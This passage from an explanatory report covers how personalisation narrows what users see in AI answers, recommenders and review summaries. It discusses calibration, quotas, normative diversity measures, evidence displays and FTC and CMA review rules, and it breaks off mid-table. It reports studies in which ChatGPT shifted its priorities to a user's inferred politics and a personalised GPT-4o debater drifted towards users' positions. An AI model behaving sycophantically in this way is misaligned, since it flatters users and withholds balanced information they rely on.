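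Political answers changed less. The students rated how closely short explanations of policies matched their own views. Giving the model their conversations made no overall difference to these ratings. When the model had correctly guessed a student's politics, though, the match was closer by 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. Most people's questions about coursework and cooking give little indication of how they vote.

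In PRISK, the profile states the user's preference, so the model doesn't have to infer it. One persona is a committed pragmatist who finds German idealism deliberately obscure. When he asked about Hegel's place in the history of philosophy, GPT-5.4 told him that Hegel often "seems to turn insight into fog". After Wang and colleagues reversed the stated preferences in the profiles, 94.8% of the responses flipped to the opposite side. If the test used only answers that already leaned towards the user, as the paper's description suggests, this figure shows that the stated preferences cause the lean, but it doesn't measure how common the lean is.

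### The same question from a Republican and a Democrat

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu tested whether ChatGPT infers a user's politics and applies them to other subjects. They gave ChatGPT-4o four opinions on gun rights, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, typical of either Republican or Democratic voters. They entered these through either its memory or its custom instructions, a text box in which users describe themselves. They then asked eight questions in new chats and compared the answers with those from an account with no stated views.

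When asked for the world's three biggest problems, ChatGPT put climate change first for the neutral account and both Democratic versions. For the Republican with custom instructions, it listed conflict, inequality and technological disruption, and left out climate change. When asked for three ways to improve the world, it gave the same persona suggestions that included stricter borders and church programmes. However, the news stories and scientific developments it chose showed no political pattern, and all the accounts received similar answers about the effects of climate change. Personalisation seems to have affected what ChatGPT prioritised more than the facts it gave.

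The researchers asked most questions only once per account, so chance may explain some of the differences. The two Republican versions shared 23% of their distinct words on average, slightly less than the 24% shared by the Republican and Democratic versions that used memory. This suggests that either word overlap is a poor measure of political content or the answers vary a lot anyway.

### Searching by conversation

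An assistant without memory can also narrow the evidence a user sees. As with a search engine, the wording of a question influences the answer, and in a conversation the next question may build on that answer.

Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) ran an early human study of conversational search. Jain and colleagues report that people in the study searched more selectively when they used language models for political explanations, which Sharma and colleagues called a "generative echo chamber". Karadal and Keküllüoğlu add that selective exposure and more polarised opinions could arise even with a model designed to be neutral. These findings concern conversational search as a format, since a user can steer a conversation whether or not the assistant remembers earlier ones.

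In a later experiment, reported in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) recruited 266 Americans to consider one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Some debated for at least ten minutes with a version of GPT-4o set up to start by opposing their view. Others debated a version that also had information about their background and opinions. A control group read a fixed statement and could search the web.

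On a five-point scale, people's opinions changed by an average of 0.75 points in the control group, 0.87 with the standard chatbot and 0.93 with the personalised one. These averages include changes in either direction, so they also include people who just answered a little differently the second time. The chatbot's position changed more, by 1.19 points in the standard version and 1.48 in the personalised one, mostly towards the user's. Participants didn't notice a significant difference in how sycophantic the two versions were. A chatbot that starts out arguing the other side may therefore come to partly agree with a user who wanted to hear opposing views.

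### The case that assistants moderate opinion

There is also a good argument that assistants will bring people closer together. A partisan channel can succeed by pleasing one side, but a company that sells one assistant to hundreds of millions of people has customers on every side and good reason to avoid obvious falsehoods. Two neighbours who share no news source may ask the same assistant about a new vaccine and get mostly the same facts. They can also ask it for the best argument against their own view, which is hard to do with a feed.

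Some of the evidence fits this view. ChatGPT gave Karadal and Keküllüoğlu's accounts similar explanations of climate change whatever their politics. As the Republican persona, the researchers wrote 20 prompts against diversity programmes and ten expressing concern about vaccination. ChatGPT replied with counterarguments and saved neither view until the researchers told it directly to remember.

The studies of memory may also use the wrong baseline for this question. They compare an assistant that has personal context with one that doesn't, but a user's alternative may be her feed. Suppose there are ten important points about the bypass. Her feed covers two, an assistant without memory would cover eight, and one with memory covers four. Memory halves the number of points the assistant covers, but she still gets twice as many as she would from her feed.

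But a shared answer may be neither politically centrist nor correct. In the ChatGPT study, the neutral account's answers shared more words with the Democratic versions' answers than with the Republican versions', and Karadal and Keküllüoğlu cite several earlier studies that found a left-leaning tendency. If everyone uses the same model, they may also all miss the same warning. The debate experiment gives little evidence that chatbots moderate opinions quickly, since people who argued with one changed their minds only slightly more than those who read a statement.

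### How to tell moderation, homogenisation and narrowing apart

Moderation means people's opinions move towards the centre. Homogenisation means people receive more similar answers or come to hold more similar opinions, whether or not these are centrist. Either can occur with or without narrowing. Movement towards the facts is a separate outcome, because the political centre can be wrong.

A convincing experiment would randomly assign people to an assistant with memory, the same assistant without memory, or their usual sources. It would have to last months for real memories to build up. Everyone would ask about the same subjects, and researchers would compare what each person saw with a list of relevant points written in advance.

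| Outcome | What researchers would measure | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | Share of the relevant points each person sees | Lower with memory than without |
| Homogenisation | Overlap between different people's answers, and the spread of their opinions | More overlap or a smaller spread than with usual sources |
| Moderation | Each person's distance from the political centre | Smaller than with usual sources, including for people who started near the centre |
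| Movement towards the facts | Answers to questions with a known correct answer | Fewer errors on both political sides |

A biased assistant can look moderate if a study leaves out people who start near the centre. Suppose opinions run from −1 on the left to 1 on the right, and an assistant draws everyone halfway towards its own position of −0.4. Someone at −1 moves to −0.7 and someone at 1 moves to 0.3, so both end up closer to the centre and to each other. But someone at 0 moves to −0.2, away from the centre. Researchers who recruited only committed partisans would mistake the pull towards the assistant's position for moderation.

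## Rules that force variety into the selection

Designers can limit a profile's influence by adding a rule about what the selection must contain. The rule can change the profile or the pool of candidates before scoring, or limit the system's choices while it learns from clicks. Most often, the rule reorders a list that the recommender has already scored. Reordering works with any recommender, but it can't bring back an item an earlier step removed.

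The simplest reordering rules penalise items that resemble those already in the list, as maximal marginal relevance does in PREFER. They make the list less repetitive but do not specify which interests or opinions it should cover.

### Matching the user's mix of interests

Suppose a viewer has watched 70 romances and 30 action films. Steck (2018) argued in *Calibrated Recommendations* that about 30% of the films a system recommends to her should be action films. He called this property calibration.

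A system that ranks films only by how likely a viewer is to watch them may recommend no action films to someone who picks romances 70% of the time and action films 30%. A film's probability is the chance that she picks its genre times the chance that she picks that film within the genre. From a public set of 20 million film ratings, Steck estimated that viewers are about 2.1 times as likely to pick a genre's top film as its tenth. This viewer is 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 times as likely to pick a romance as an action film, so even the tenth romance ranks above the best action film, and romances fill a list of ten.

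For the same reason, a minimum weight in the profile doesn't guarantee that anything from a class will appear. The weight raises an item's score, but the item still has to outscore the others. Action films make up 30% of this viewer's profile, yet none appear in her list. In the three-aspect example, the warning still wouldn't have been selected if safety's weight had been kept at 10%. With colour at 72%, the second colour sentence would have scored 0.06 and the warning 0.05.

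Steck's remedy compares p(g), the share of genre g in the user's history, with q(g), its share in the recommendations. He used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions is from another:

C(p, q) = Σ p(g) log [p(g) / q̃(g)], where q̃(g) = 0.99q(g) + 0.01p(g)

The small adjustment in q̃ prevents division by zero when a genre is missing. The system then looks for the list that maximises

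(1 − λ) × (sum of the films' scores) − λ × C(p, q)

A higher λ gives the mix more weight. Checking every possible list would take too long, so the system adds one film at a time, choosing whichever raises the total most.

With natural logarithms, a list of ten romances has a divergence of 1.13. Replacing one romance with an action film lowers it to 0.15, and replacing three lowers it to zero. The first replacement accounts for most of the drop because this measure heavily penalises the complete absence of a genre.

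The penalty is much weaker for tiny interests. If safety makes up 1% of a parent's profile, a selection of ten sentences with no warning has a divergence of 0.04. Including one warning raises it to 0.07, because one sentence in ten is far more than 1%. Calibration would therefore favour leaving out the warning about the jamming buckle.

Calibration also can't introduce an interest missing from the user's history. Steck acknowledged that plain calibration doesn't help users escape a filter bubble, and suggested blending the user's genre mix with one that includes every genre. If an even split between four genres makes up 20% of the target, each genre gets at least 5%. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025) point out in their survey, *Calibrated Recommendations*, that plain calibration can even reduce variety for someone with a single interest.

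A fixed mix also doesn't change with the time of day. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Spotify has used on its home page since March 2025. It uses a user's past listening, her device, the hour and the day to predict which mix of music and podcasts she is most likely to play from. The system is a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns which choices work in which situations by trying them. It uses 1.5% of its choices for exploration.

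### Minimum quotas

A quota forbids a lopsided list rather than just penalising it, as calibration does. *Balanced News Using Constrained Bandit-based Personalization* (Kapoor, Keswani and colleagues, 2018) describes a prototype search engine for American news that learned from users' clicks within fixed limits. By default, at least 20% of the articles were liberal and at least 20% conservative, so clicks controlled only the other 60%. A second feed, shown alongside for comparison, had no limits and could become entirely liberal or entirely conservative.

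In the two-topic feed, a 20% minimum for sport would have held science at 80% from about the eighth round. The feed would then get 58 clicks per 100 posts, compared with 60 for a feed that showed only science.

Li, Heitz and colleagues (2025), in *D-RDW*, developed a method that lets news editors set such quotas. It finds candidates by moving from a reader to the articles she clicked on, to other readers of those articles, and on to what else they read. It then chooses the final list by solving an optimisation problem. With minimum quotas, the problem is to

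maximise Σ rᵢxᵢ

subject to Σ xᵢ = N, and Σ xᵢ ≥ mₖ over the items in each required class k

Here rᵢ is the relevance of item i, and xᵢ is 1 if the system selects the item and 0 if it doesn't. N is the number of places, and mₖ is the minimum for class k. D-RDW uses exact numbers instead of minimums, such as 15 political articles out of 20. If it can't find 20 articles that fit, it looks for a shorter list that fits and fills the remaining places at random.

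### Changing the profile or the candidates

In *How to Diversify any Personalized Recommender?*, Slokom, Daniil and Hollink (2024) edited a recommender's input and left the recommender itself unchanged. Their method identifies the categories a user usually reads, predicts what else she might like from the choices of similar users, and keeps only predictions from outside her usual categories. It then adds some of these to her profile as if she had clicked on them. For example, a politics reader's profile might gain a gardening article if similar users also like gardening. A second version also removes some of her real clicks at random to keep the profile about the same size.

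Editing the profile can change which items the recommender finds in the first place, but it doesn't guarantee any gardening items will appear. It also makes the profile a less accurate record of what she did. Slokom and colleagues suggest that users could review the altered profile, which would at least let them see the additions.

Newer methods for news change the pool of candidate articles. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) includes several perspectives when gathering that pool. *Constructing Political Coordinates* (2025) draws articles from readers with opposing views and adjusts the selection to the user's existing biases on each topic. Someone who is conservative on tax but liberal on abortion would get articles that challenge each position. This can vary what each person sees without giving everyone the same list.

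### A summary that must carry a warning

Suppose the summary of the car seat has room for three sentences, and the parent's profile gives the candidates these scores:

| Sentence | Class | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| It costs less than similar seats | Price | 0.60 |
| Shops often discount it | Price | 0.50 |
| The red fabric looks good | Looks | 0.35 |
| The padding is soft | Comfort | 0.05 |
| The buckle can jam | Safety | 0.01 |

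Without a quota, the summary has two sentences about price and one about the fabric, with a total relevance of 1.45. If the designers require at least one safety warning whenever the reviews contain one, the warning replaces the sentence about the fabric, and the total falls by 23% to 1.11. If they also require a sentence about looks, the fabric sentence returns and the one about discounts drops out instead. Lengthening the summary to four sentences would make room for the warning without displacing anything, and may be the better solution.

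One sentence can also fill several quotas. The buckle warning is negative, safety-related and rare, so a summary that must include one sentence of each kind could meet all three requirements with that warning alone and contain no other criticism.

The quota only works if the system can identify warnings. Suppose its classifier finds 80% of the 20 buckle reports but wrongly flags 1% of the other 1,980 reviews. It would then flag 16 real warnings and about 20 false ones. Because the system still maximises relevance, it will pick the flagged review that best fits the parent's profile, which could easily be one that warns about a price rise. A safer rule would pick the flagged review that describes the most serious problem.

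A language model that summarises the selected sentences could still drop the warning or tone it down, so the designers need to check the summary as well as the selection.

### Variety of what?

A quota that increases one kind of variety may do little to increase another. Li and colleagues tested D-RDW on articles from the Danish newspaper *Ekstra Bladet*, using quotas for the articles' sentiment and the political parties they mention. They sorted the articles into five party classes, including articles that mention only the opposition and articles that mention no party.

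| Share of article pairs that differ, in lists of 20 | Random selection | D-RDW with quotas |
|---|---|---|
| By topic category | 84% | 81% |
| By party class | 35% | 79% |

The random lists had the most varied topics of all the systems tested but very little political variety, probably because most articles mentioned no party. A reader could therefore read about many topics without encountering a dissenting view.

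Removing repetition from a summary doesn't necessarily bring in criticism. A summary can praise a seat's price, fabric and delivery without repeating itself or mentioning a fault. "The buckle is easy to close" and "the buckle is hard to close" use almost the same words, so a system that measures similarity by wording may even treat the complaint as a repetition of the praise and leave it out.

Even a quota of one critical sentence may not help, because a complaint that the red is too dark would fill it without mentioning the buckle. Similarly, an article that only ridicules the opposition still counts as mentioning it.

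### Measuring variety against a purpose

Entropy and the share of differing pairs are descriptive measures of variety. Normative measures compare a selection with a target based on what the news is supposed to achieve. *Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020) derives such targets from four models of democracy described by the legal scholar Natali Helberger. Suppose 80% of the available articles favour the bypass and 20% oppose it.

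| Model | Purpose of the news | Target mix, for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Serve each reader's own interests | No target for opinions |
| Participatory | Prepare citizens to take part in public life | 80% and 20% |
| Deliberative | Help people compare opposing views | 50% and 50% |
| Critical | Give space to people who usually have little | 20% and 80% |

The paper treats none of these models as the best and leaves the choice to media companies. Its five measures cover how well recommendations fit a reader's tastes, how much the news shown to different readers overlaps, how emotional the articles are, which opinions they contain, and whether they mention people from minorities.

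Two years later, Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022), in *RADio*, put all five on a common scale from 0 to 1. RADio compares the proportions Q in a recommended list with reference proportions P, such as those in all available articles:

distance = √[H((P + Q)/2) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)]

H is Shannon entropy in bits. A list split evenly over the bypass has a distance of 0 from the deliberative target and 0.27 from the participatory target.

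RADio also gives an article less weight the further down the list it appears. The weight is 1 divided by its position, so in a list of ten the first article counts for 34% of the total and the last for 3.4%. An editor could meet a 10% quota for opponents of the bypass by always putting them last, but RADio would count their share as only 3.4%.

A high diversity score isn't necessarily good. Vrijenhoek and colleagues tested six recommenders on Microsoft News data and measured how much the political actors in the recommended articles differed from those in the available articles. Random selection scored highest, at 0.26, compared with 0.12 to 0.14 for the others. A critical news site would aim for a high score on this measure, but the random lists reached theirs without favouring neglected views. More recently, *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations*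 (2025) applied normative measures to frames, the angles from which articles present an issue.

### What happened when people used these systems

Spotify tested its new system live against calibration based on each user's last 90 days. Users became 36.6% more likely to play a podcast that the home page showed them, and 3.93% more likely to play any recommendation. Total listening time rose by 1.28%. Offering more of a neglected kind of content at the right moment can therefore increase engagement. But the 36.6% is an increase in plays per showing, which would also rise if the system showed podcasts to fewer, keener users. Both groups had some form of calibration, so the comparison doesn't show what calibration achieves over no calibration.

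Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating The Effects of Calibrated Popularity Bias Mitigation*, compared calibrated with uncalibrated recommendations on a live service. The calibrated recommendations matched the mix of popular and less popular items to each user's past choices. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach report in their survey that this promoted less popular items without lowering the click rate. They warn that such tests often last only a few weeks, which makes long-term effects hard to predict.

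User studies also suggest that moderate changes don't annoy people. The survey describes a study by Alves and colleagues with 500 participants, in which calibration steered people towards less popular, lower-budget films without lowering their ratings of the recommendations. Participants reported noticing the change only when an explanation pointed it out. In a study of 40 Spotify users by Ungruh and colleagues, different levels of popularity affected which songs people chose but had no significant effect on satisfaction, though such a small study could have missed a modest effect. In another study, 32 people rated recipes and preferred varied or calibrated suggestions to ones that just resembled their shopping.

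These trials concern music, films and food. Someone who doesn't mind an unfamiliar song may still mind an article that criticises her party.

For political content, the better evidence comes from the social media experiments described earlier. When Facebook users saw more opposing posts, they were slightly less likely to react to each one, but changing YouTube's recommendations did lead users to watch a more balanced mix of news. Added variety can therefore change what people consume, but by less than it changes what they see. If a quota triples the number of opposing articles and readers become half as likely to open each one, they open only 1.5 times as many as before.

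Most tests involve no users. Of the 53 papers on calibration in the survey, 88% relied on stored data. These tests measure accuracy by checking whether a system recommends items that people chose in the past, so they can't show how people would respond to articles they never had the chance to read.

Slokom and colleagues' tests were of this kind. Adding items to profiles barely changed accuracy for news, but for books, one recommender's accuracy fell from 0.347 to 0.291 (on a scale from 0 to 1) when the additions made up 5% of the profile. The researchers counted a greater distance between recommendations and past tastes as an improvement, the opposite of Steck's goal.

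Part of that improvement may not be real. One of the recommenders offered everyone the most popular books. With 1% additions, it was just as accurate, recommended the same number of books and spread its recommendations just as evenly, yet the distance between its recommendations and users' tastes rose from 0.063 to 0.199. The recommendations can hardly have changed that much, so the increase probably comes from the profiles used for comparison.

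Li and colleagues calculated D-RDW's accuracy from the scores it gave individual articles, so this doesn't show how many clicks a newspaper would lose by following the quotas.

### False balance

A quota can make a weak claim look strong. If nearly all the research on a vaccine finds it safe, an equal quota for "safe" and "unsafe" would give half the list to a few poor studies. A participatory target avoids this by matching the proportions in the available articles, but those may be misleading too if newspapers prefer to report controversy.

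One answer is to apply quotas to opinions and leave factual questions to the evidence. Gârbacea (2026) takes a similar position on AI models in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, arguing that a model may adapt its tone and level of detail to the user, but that accuracy and safety-critical information should be the same for everyone. She also proposes satisfying users' preferences within limits that protect diverse viewpoints. This division is hard to apply to the bypass, because people disagree both about whether they want a new road and about how much traffic it would remove.

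The buckle warning can also create a false impression, because it takes up one of the summary's three sentences although only 20 of 2,000 reviewers reported the fault. Including those figures in the summary would largely solve this.

### Choice, skipping and the choice of classes

Some readers may not want a company to decide what is good for them. Under the liberal model, a diet of cat videos and celebrity news is acceptable if people freely choose it, although the recommender should still tell them about major issues, especially around elections. Gârbacea replies that people also have preferences about their preferences, and that many don't want to be trapped in a filter bubble. This justifies a quota for those people, but not for someone who knows what she is missing and is happy without it. The objection is weaker for safety warnings, because a parent who asks only about price isn't choosing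 a seat with a faulty buckle.

Users may also skip whatever the rule adds. A fixed quota keeps the same minimum whatever they click on, but the skipped items waste space. *Constructing Political Coordinates* also notes that some people may become more polarised when they see diverse views, which is one reason to adjust the selection to the reader.

Someone also has to define the classes. Kapoor and colleagues' prototype had two, liberal and conservative, and took its labels from AllSides, a company that rates political bias in the news. A socialist or libertarian article had to count as one or the other. In RADio's tests, a person counted as a minority voice if the software couldn't link the name to a Wikipedia page. That definition excludes a famous politician from an ethnic minority and includes an unknown businessman from the majority.

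Defenders of quotas can reply that every recommender favours some things over others, and that an explicit rule is easier to challenge than a score learned from clicks. Li and colleagues chose topics, parties and sentiment partly because editors already understand them. In 2020, Vrijenhoek and colleagues argued that any system that promotes one kind of voice should state its criteria and methods and let others audit them. Openness lets people find the problem with the Wikipedia rule, although it doesn't fix a bad definition by itself.

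### Weighing severity as well as frequency

A frequency-based summary favours faded fabric over a jamming buckle if more reviewers mention the fabric. One could instead rank problems by

priority = share of reviewers who report it × severity × probability that the reports are right

Suppose 400 of the 2,000 reviewers report fading, which is certainly real and has a severity of 1. Its priority is 0.2 × 1 × 1 = 0.2. If the buckle has a severity of 100 and the 20 reports are 90% likely to be right, its priority is 0.01 × 100 × 0.9 = 0.9, so it ranks first. With a severity of 10, its priority would be 0.09 and it would rank second. The ranking therefore depends heavily on the severity someone chooses, which should probably reflect the possible injury rather than how upset the reviewers sound.

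Very high severities also make the system easy to abuse. A rival manufacturer could post one false report that the seat caught fire. With a severity of 10,000 and a 50% chance of being right, that report would score 2.5 and outrank the buckle. Requiring a second report would make this harder, but it could delay a real warning. The system might instead show the report, label it as coming from one reviewer, and send it to a person to check.

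The share of reviewers who report a fault is only a rough guide to how often it occurs. People with a jammed buckle may be more likely to write a review, while those who review the seat in the first week may not have discovered the problem yet.

Multiplying by severity still doesn't guarantee a warning a place in the summary, since enough complaints about fading could outrank it. A combined rule could reserve a place for the most serious credible problem above some threshold and fill the rest by relevance to the user. If several problems pass the threshold, the summary could grow longer to include them.

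Severity can also depend on the user. Traces of nuts in a snack are harmless to most people but dangerous to someone with a nut allergy. A system could use the higher of the general severity and the severity for that user. The profile could then raise the nut warning's severity for someone with an allergy, but it couldn't lower the buckle warning's severity for a parent who usually asks about colours.

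## Showing users the evidence behind a summary

A quota can force a warning into a summary, but readers still can't tell what else the system left out. Designers can also help them check by showing some of the evidence beside the summary or one click away. How much this helps depends on what evidence is shown and whether readers look at it.

### Five kinds of display

| Display | What it can reveal | What it can still hide |
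|---|---|---|
| Links to source passages | A claim that the sources don't support, or that the summary has toned down | Anything the summary doesn't mention |
| Counts of supporting and opposing sources | A claim that few people make or many dispute | Points without a count, and reviews outside the count |
| A fixed place for negative points | The existence of complaints | A serious complaint, if a trivial one fills the place |
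| A notice that the selection is personalised | The fact that other people may see something else | What they see |
| A one-click generic version | What the profile changed | Whatever both versions leave out |

The notice gives the least information, but without it a reader, like the participants in the film study by Alves and colleagues, may not realise that anything has changed.

The generic version is useful for comparison, but it doesn't cover everything in the reviews. For example, someone who switched from PREFER's colour summary of the washcloth to the generic one would still have missed the caution about the face.

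A summary can also mislead when its section for negative points is empty. "No complaints found" means very little if the system searched only the ten reviews it picked for this reader, rather than all of them.

### What a citation proves

Suppose 200 people have reviewed a kettle and each makes one point. Seventy praise how fast it boils, 60 like the colour, 40 like the price, and 30 report that the lid falls open when they pour. A shopper whose profile favours colour gets a summary with two points, that the kettle looks good and that it boils fast. Each point links to a review that supports it.

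Two measures describe this summary:

precision = points in the summary that the reviews support / all points in the summary = 2/2 = 100%

recall = points from the reviews that the summary includes / all points in the reviews = 2/4 = 50%

The shopper can use the links to check the summary's precision, but not its recall, because for that she would need to know that the reviews make four points. Adding 20 more links to reviews that praise the colour would make the summary look better supported, but its recall would still be 50%.

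Links do catch some failures. If a summary mentioned a "slightly loose lid" and the link led to a review by someone who had scalded her hand, the reader would see that the summary had understated the complaint. It also helps to link to the whole review instead of a single sentence, because reviewers often make several points, and someone who loves the colour may go on to complain about the lid.

### "Many users" of whom?

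A phrase such as "many users" seems to tell the reader how common an opinion is. In PREFER, it describes only the evidence that the system has already selected for her. After choosing sentences that fit the profile, the system assigns each one to its main aspect and counts the different reviewers behind each aspect:

nₖ = number of reviewers with a selected sentence whose main aspect is k

It then sorts the aspects into high, middle and low groups, with cut-offs about one third and two thirds of the way up the ranking by count. The language model is instructed to use phrases such as "many users", "some users" and "a few users" to reflect the strength of the evidence. Roy and colleagues describe the three groups as themes mentioned by many, some and few reviewers, but this is true only within the selection.

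Suppose the system picks ten sentences about the kettle for the shopper who likes colour, each from a different reviewer.

| Point | All 200 reviewers | The ten selected |
|---|---|---|
| Boils fast | 70 (35%) | 3 (30%) |
| Good colour | 60 (30%) | 7 (70%) |
| Good price | 40 (20%) | 0 |
| Lid falls open | 30 (15%) | 0 |

If each point counts as a separate aspect, colour falls in the high group and speed in the middle one. The summary may report that many users like the colour and some find that the kettle boils fast, even though more reviewers praised the speed. The 30 complaints about the lid are missing. This is unlikely to be chance, since ten reviewers drawn at random would include at least one of the 30 who complained about 80% of the time.

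The groups are also relative. If the system had selected only three sentences, two about colour and one about speed, colour would still be in the high group, and "many users" could mean two people. The count doesn't separate praise from criticism either. If four of the seven colour sentences had complained that the paint chips, all seven would still have counted towards colour.

Other systems that filter reviews before summarising them can have the same problem. For example, the system by Mufti and colleagues summarises only the reviews that best match the user's interests and usual sentiment. If the user mostly writes positive reviews, any count within that sample would tend to understate complaints.

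### Counting over all the reviews

Replacing "many users" with "60 of 200 reviewers" would correct the impression about colour, but the summary would still omit the lid problem. A careful reader might notice that colour and speed account for only 130 of the 200 reviewers. In real reviews, people make several points each, so the counts wouldn't reveal that something was missing. The display therefore has to include counts for points that the summary leaves out, such as "30 of 200 reviewers report that the lid falls open", regardless of the user's profile.

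PREFER assigns every review sentence to aspects before any user arrives, so it could count the reviewers who mention each aspect across the whole set with little extra computation. But its aspects are too broad to pick out the lid, so it would need finer topics. It would also need separate counts for positive and negative sentences.

Counting errors matter much less for the kettle than for the car seat with the jamming buckle. At the error rates in the earlier example, more than half of the flagged buckle reports were false, but the same software would count about 26 kettle lid complaints instead of 30, which is close enough. For rare warnings, the display should link each count to its reviews so that readers can check them.

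The choice of denominator can also change how serious a fault looks. If 5,000 people bought the kettle, the 30 complaints come from 15% of reviewers but only 0.6% of buyers. The true share of faulty lids could be well above 0.6%, because most buyers didn't leave a review, or below 15%, because people with a faulty lid may be more likely to leave one. "30 of 200 reviewers" is accurate as long as the shop doesn't present it as the failure rate.

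In 2023, Amazon introduced AI-generated review summaries, short paragraphs on product pages with buttons for features such as ease of use. Pressing a button brought up reviews that mentioned the feature, so a reader could find the complaints behind the summary. If some reviews of a kettle complain about its lid, a button for the lid would lead her to them. Without that button, she would have to think of searching for lids herself.

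### Labels and hidden results in web search

Experiments on web search give some idea of how people respond when a display draws attention to one-sided reading. Rieger, Draws and colleagues (2021), in *This Item Might Reinforce Your Opinion*, studied 328 people with strong opinions on one of four topics, such as school uniforms or whether milk is healthy. Each participant saw 12 search results, six on each side. For some, the page hid the four results that agreed most strongly with their opinion. A label in place of each hidden result warned of confirmation bias, advised choosing another result, and had a button to reveal the hidden one. For others, the page hid four random results behind the same label. A control group saw all 12 results.

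In a follow-up with 307 people, Rieger, Draws and colleagues (2024) also tested the label without hiding anything (*Nudges to Mitigate Confirmation Bias during Web Search on Debated Topics*). The table shows the average share of clicks on results that agreed with the participant.

| Display | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary results | 58% | 53% |
| Strongly agreeing results labelled but visible | Not tested | 41% |
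| Strongly agreeing results labelled and hidden | 34% | 34% |
| Random results labelled and hidden | 54% | 56% |

Hiding agreeing results clearly reduced clicks on them, but this doesn't mean that people became more open-minded. With four of the six agreeing results hidden, only two of the eight visible ones agreed with the participant. In the 2021 study, hidden results got about 10% of clicks. If people had spread the other 90% evenly over the visible results, agreeing results would have received 10% + 0.9 × 25%, or about 33% of all clicks. The actual figure was 34%, so most of the drop could have come from people clicking on whichever results were visible.

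The random condition supports this explanation, because hidden results drew just as few clicks when the label was wrong. A search company could therefore use the same design to steer people away from any results it chose. When labelled results stayed visible, people seemed to avoid them only if the results really did match their views, though the evidence for this difference did not meet the study's strict threshold. Rieger and colleagues concluded from the two studies that designers should prefer labels that leave results visible.

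The effect of the label alone is also less certain than the effect of hiding. The drop from 53% to 41% is about 2.4 times its standard error, which would be fairly convincing for a single planned comparison but is weaker evidence in a study with five groups. The displays had no detectable effect on how much people changed their opinions. Participants who clicked on nothing changed theirs about as much as those who opened results, perhaps because they had read the titles and snippets.

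The most worrying result for source links is that 56% of people with hidden results in the 2024 study never pressed the button to reveal any. More people might open an ordinary source link, since it doesn't come with advice to choose something else. Still, a design that relies on readers clicking through to find a warning will probably fail many of them.

Other experiments with labels have had mixed results. *Navigating the Thin Line* (2024) reports a study of 257 people who searched for information on atheism, intellectual property or school uniforms, some with AI-predicted labels showing each result's position. Labels increased the variety of positions people read only in an unplanned analysis that excluded the 19% who had not selected any result. Search results slanted against people's views led them to read more opposing material, but also seemed to make them use the search page less.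 *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People* (2023) tested labels with and without explanations and found no evidence that the explanations affected changes in people's opinions.

### A tightrope walker in the browser

A display can also show people what they have been reading over time. Munson, Lee and Resnick (2013), in *Encouraging Reading of Diverse Political Viewpoints with a Browser Widget*, tested a browser extension called Balancer. It showed a person on a tightrope who leaned further as the user's visits to news sites became more one-sided. Users with an unbalanced week also got suggestions for sites from the centre or the other side. A control group got no feedback for the first 28 days, and the researchers compared everyone's visits in the 28 days before installation with their visits in the 28 days after.

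Among people who mostly visited left-leaning sites, those who received feedback moved slightly further towards balance than the control group (p = 0.015). For a typical user with 187 news visits in four weeks, this amounted to about four extra visits to a strongly right-leaning site, or 20 to a neutral one. The estimated effect was larger among people who mostly visited right-leaning sites, at seven or 40 extra visits, but this group had only about 42 people and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.67). The upper end of the paper's headline figure, one to two extra visits a week to opposing sites, comes from this uncertain estimate.

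Even this small effect may overstate how most people would respond. Participants had chosen to install a tool for balancing their reading, and the suggested sites may have contributed as much to the effect as the tightrope walker. The score was an average over sites, so someone who split her visits between the most partisan sites on each side could get the same score as someone who read only neutral ones.

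Munson and colleagues expected information to work best when people see it before choosing what to read, because they can still act on it. By that reasoning, a count beside a review summary has an advantage over Balancer, because the shopper sees it before she buys the kettle. But these experiments on search and news didn't test AI summaries or product warnings, so they can't show how many shoppers would notice the count or change their minds.

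### When leaving out complaints breaks the rules

In the United States, a shop can probably leave the lid complaints out of a summary without breaking the federal rule on consumer reviews. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule, which took effect in October 2024, bars a business from presenting the reviews on its site as most or all of those it received while suppressing some for their low ratings or negative sentiment. The rule's text, attached to the FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), defines suppressed reviews as "not displayable". The 30 complaints are still on the kettle's page, so they don't seem to meet that definition.

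FTC staff take a similar view of sorting in their published answers to businesses. They say a site that puts all its five-star reviews first doesn't break the rule, but arranging reviews so that people have difficulty knowing about or finding the negative ones could still violate Section 5 of the FTC Act, a broader ban on unfair or deceptive practices. Section 5 looks like a more plausible basis than the rule for a case against a one-sided summary, especially if the shop makes the full reviews hard to reach. The staff answers aren't a definitive reading of the law, and they discuss AI-generated avatars but not AI summaries.

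The rule also requires disclosures of a reviewer's ties to the company to be unavoidable, so people must be able to see them without clicking a link or hovering over an icon. This standard doesn't apply to product warnings, but designers could sensibly adopt it for them, which would rule out showing a lid complaint only behind a source link.

KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026), a law firm's note, reports that the FTC sent warning letters about its Consumer Reviews Rule to ten unnamed companies in December 2025. Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule* describes the letters as the first public enforcement action under the rule. Courts can impose penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, but the letters were not formal findings that the companies had broken the rule.

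In March 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) was also investigating how the car marketplace Autotrader and the review company Feefo treat negative reviews, according to the law firm Wiggin (2026). The CMA's *Fake reviews guidance* explains that British law bans publishing reviews or "consumer review information" in a misleading way. That wording may cover an AI summary more easily than the American definition of suppression does. Neither country's authorities appear to have applied their review rules to an AI summary in a public case yet.

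## Letting users switch off, edit or reset their profile

A shopper who learns that her review summary is personalised may want to change the profile behind it, or have no profile at all. Users may have up to five kinds of control, which affect different parts of the data.

| Control | What changes | What may survive |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting an item | The estimate for that item, and perhaps for similar ones | The clicks that led the system to suggest it |
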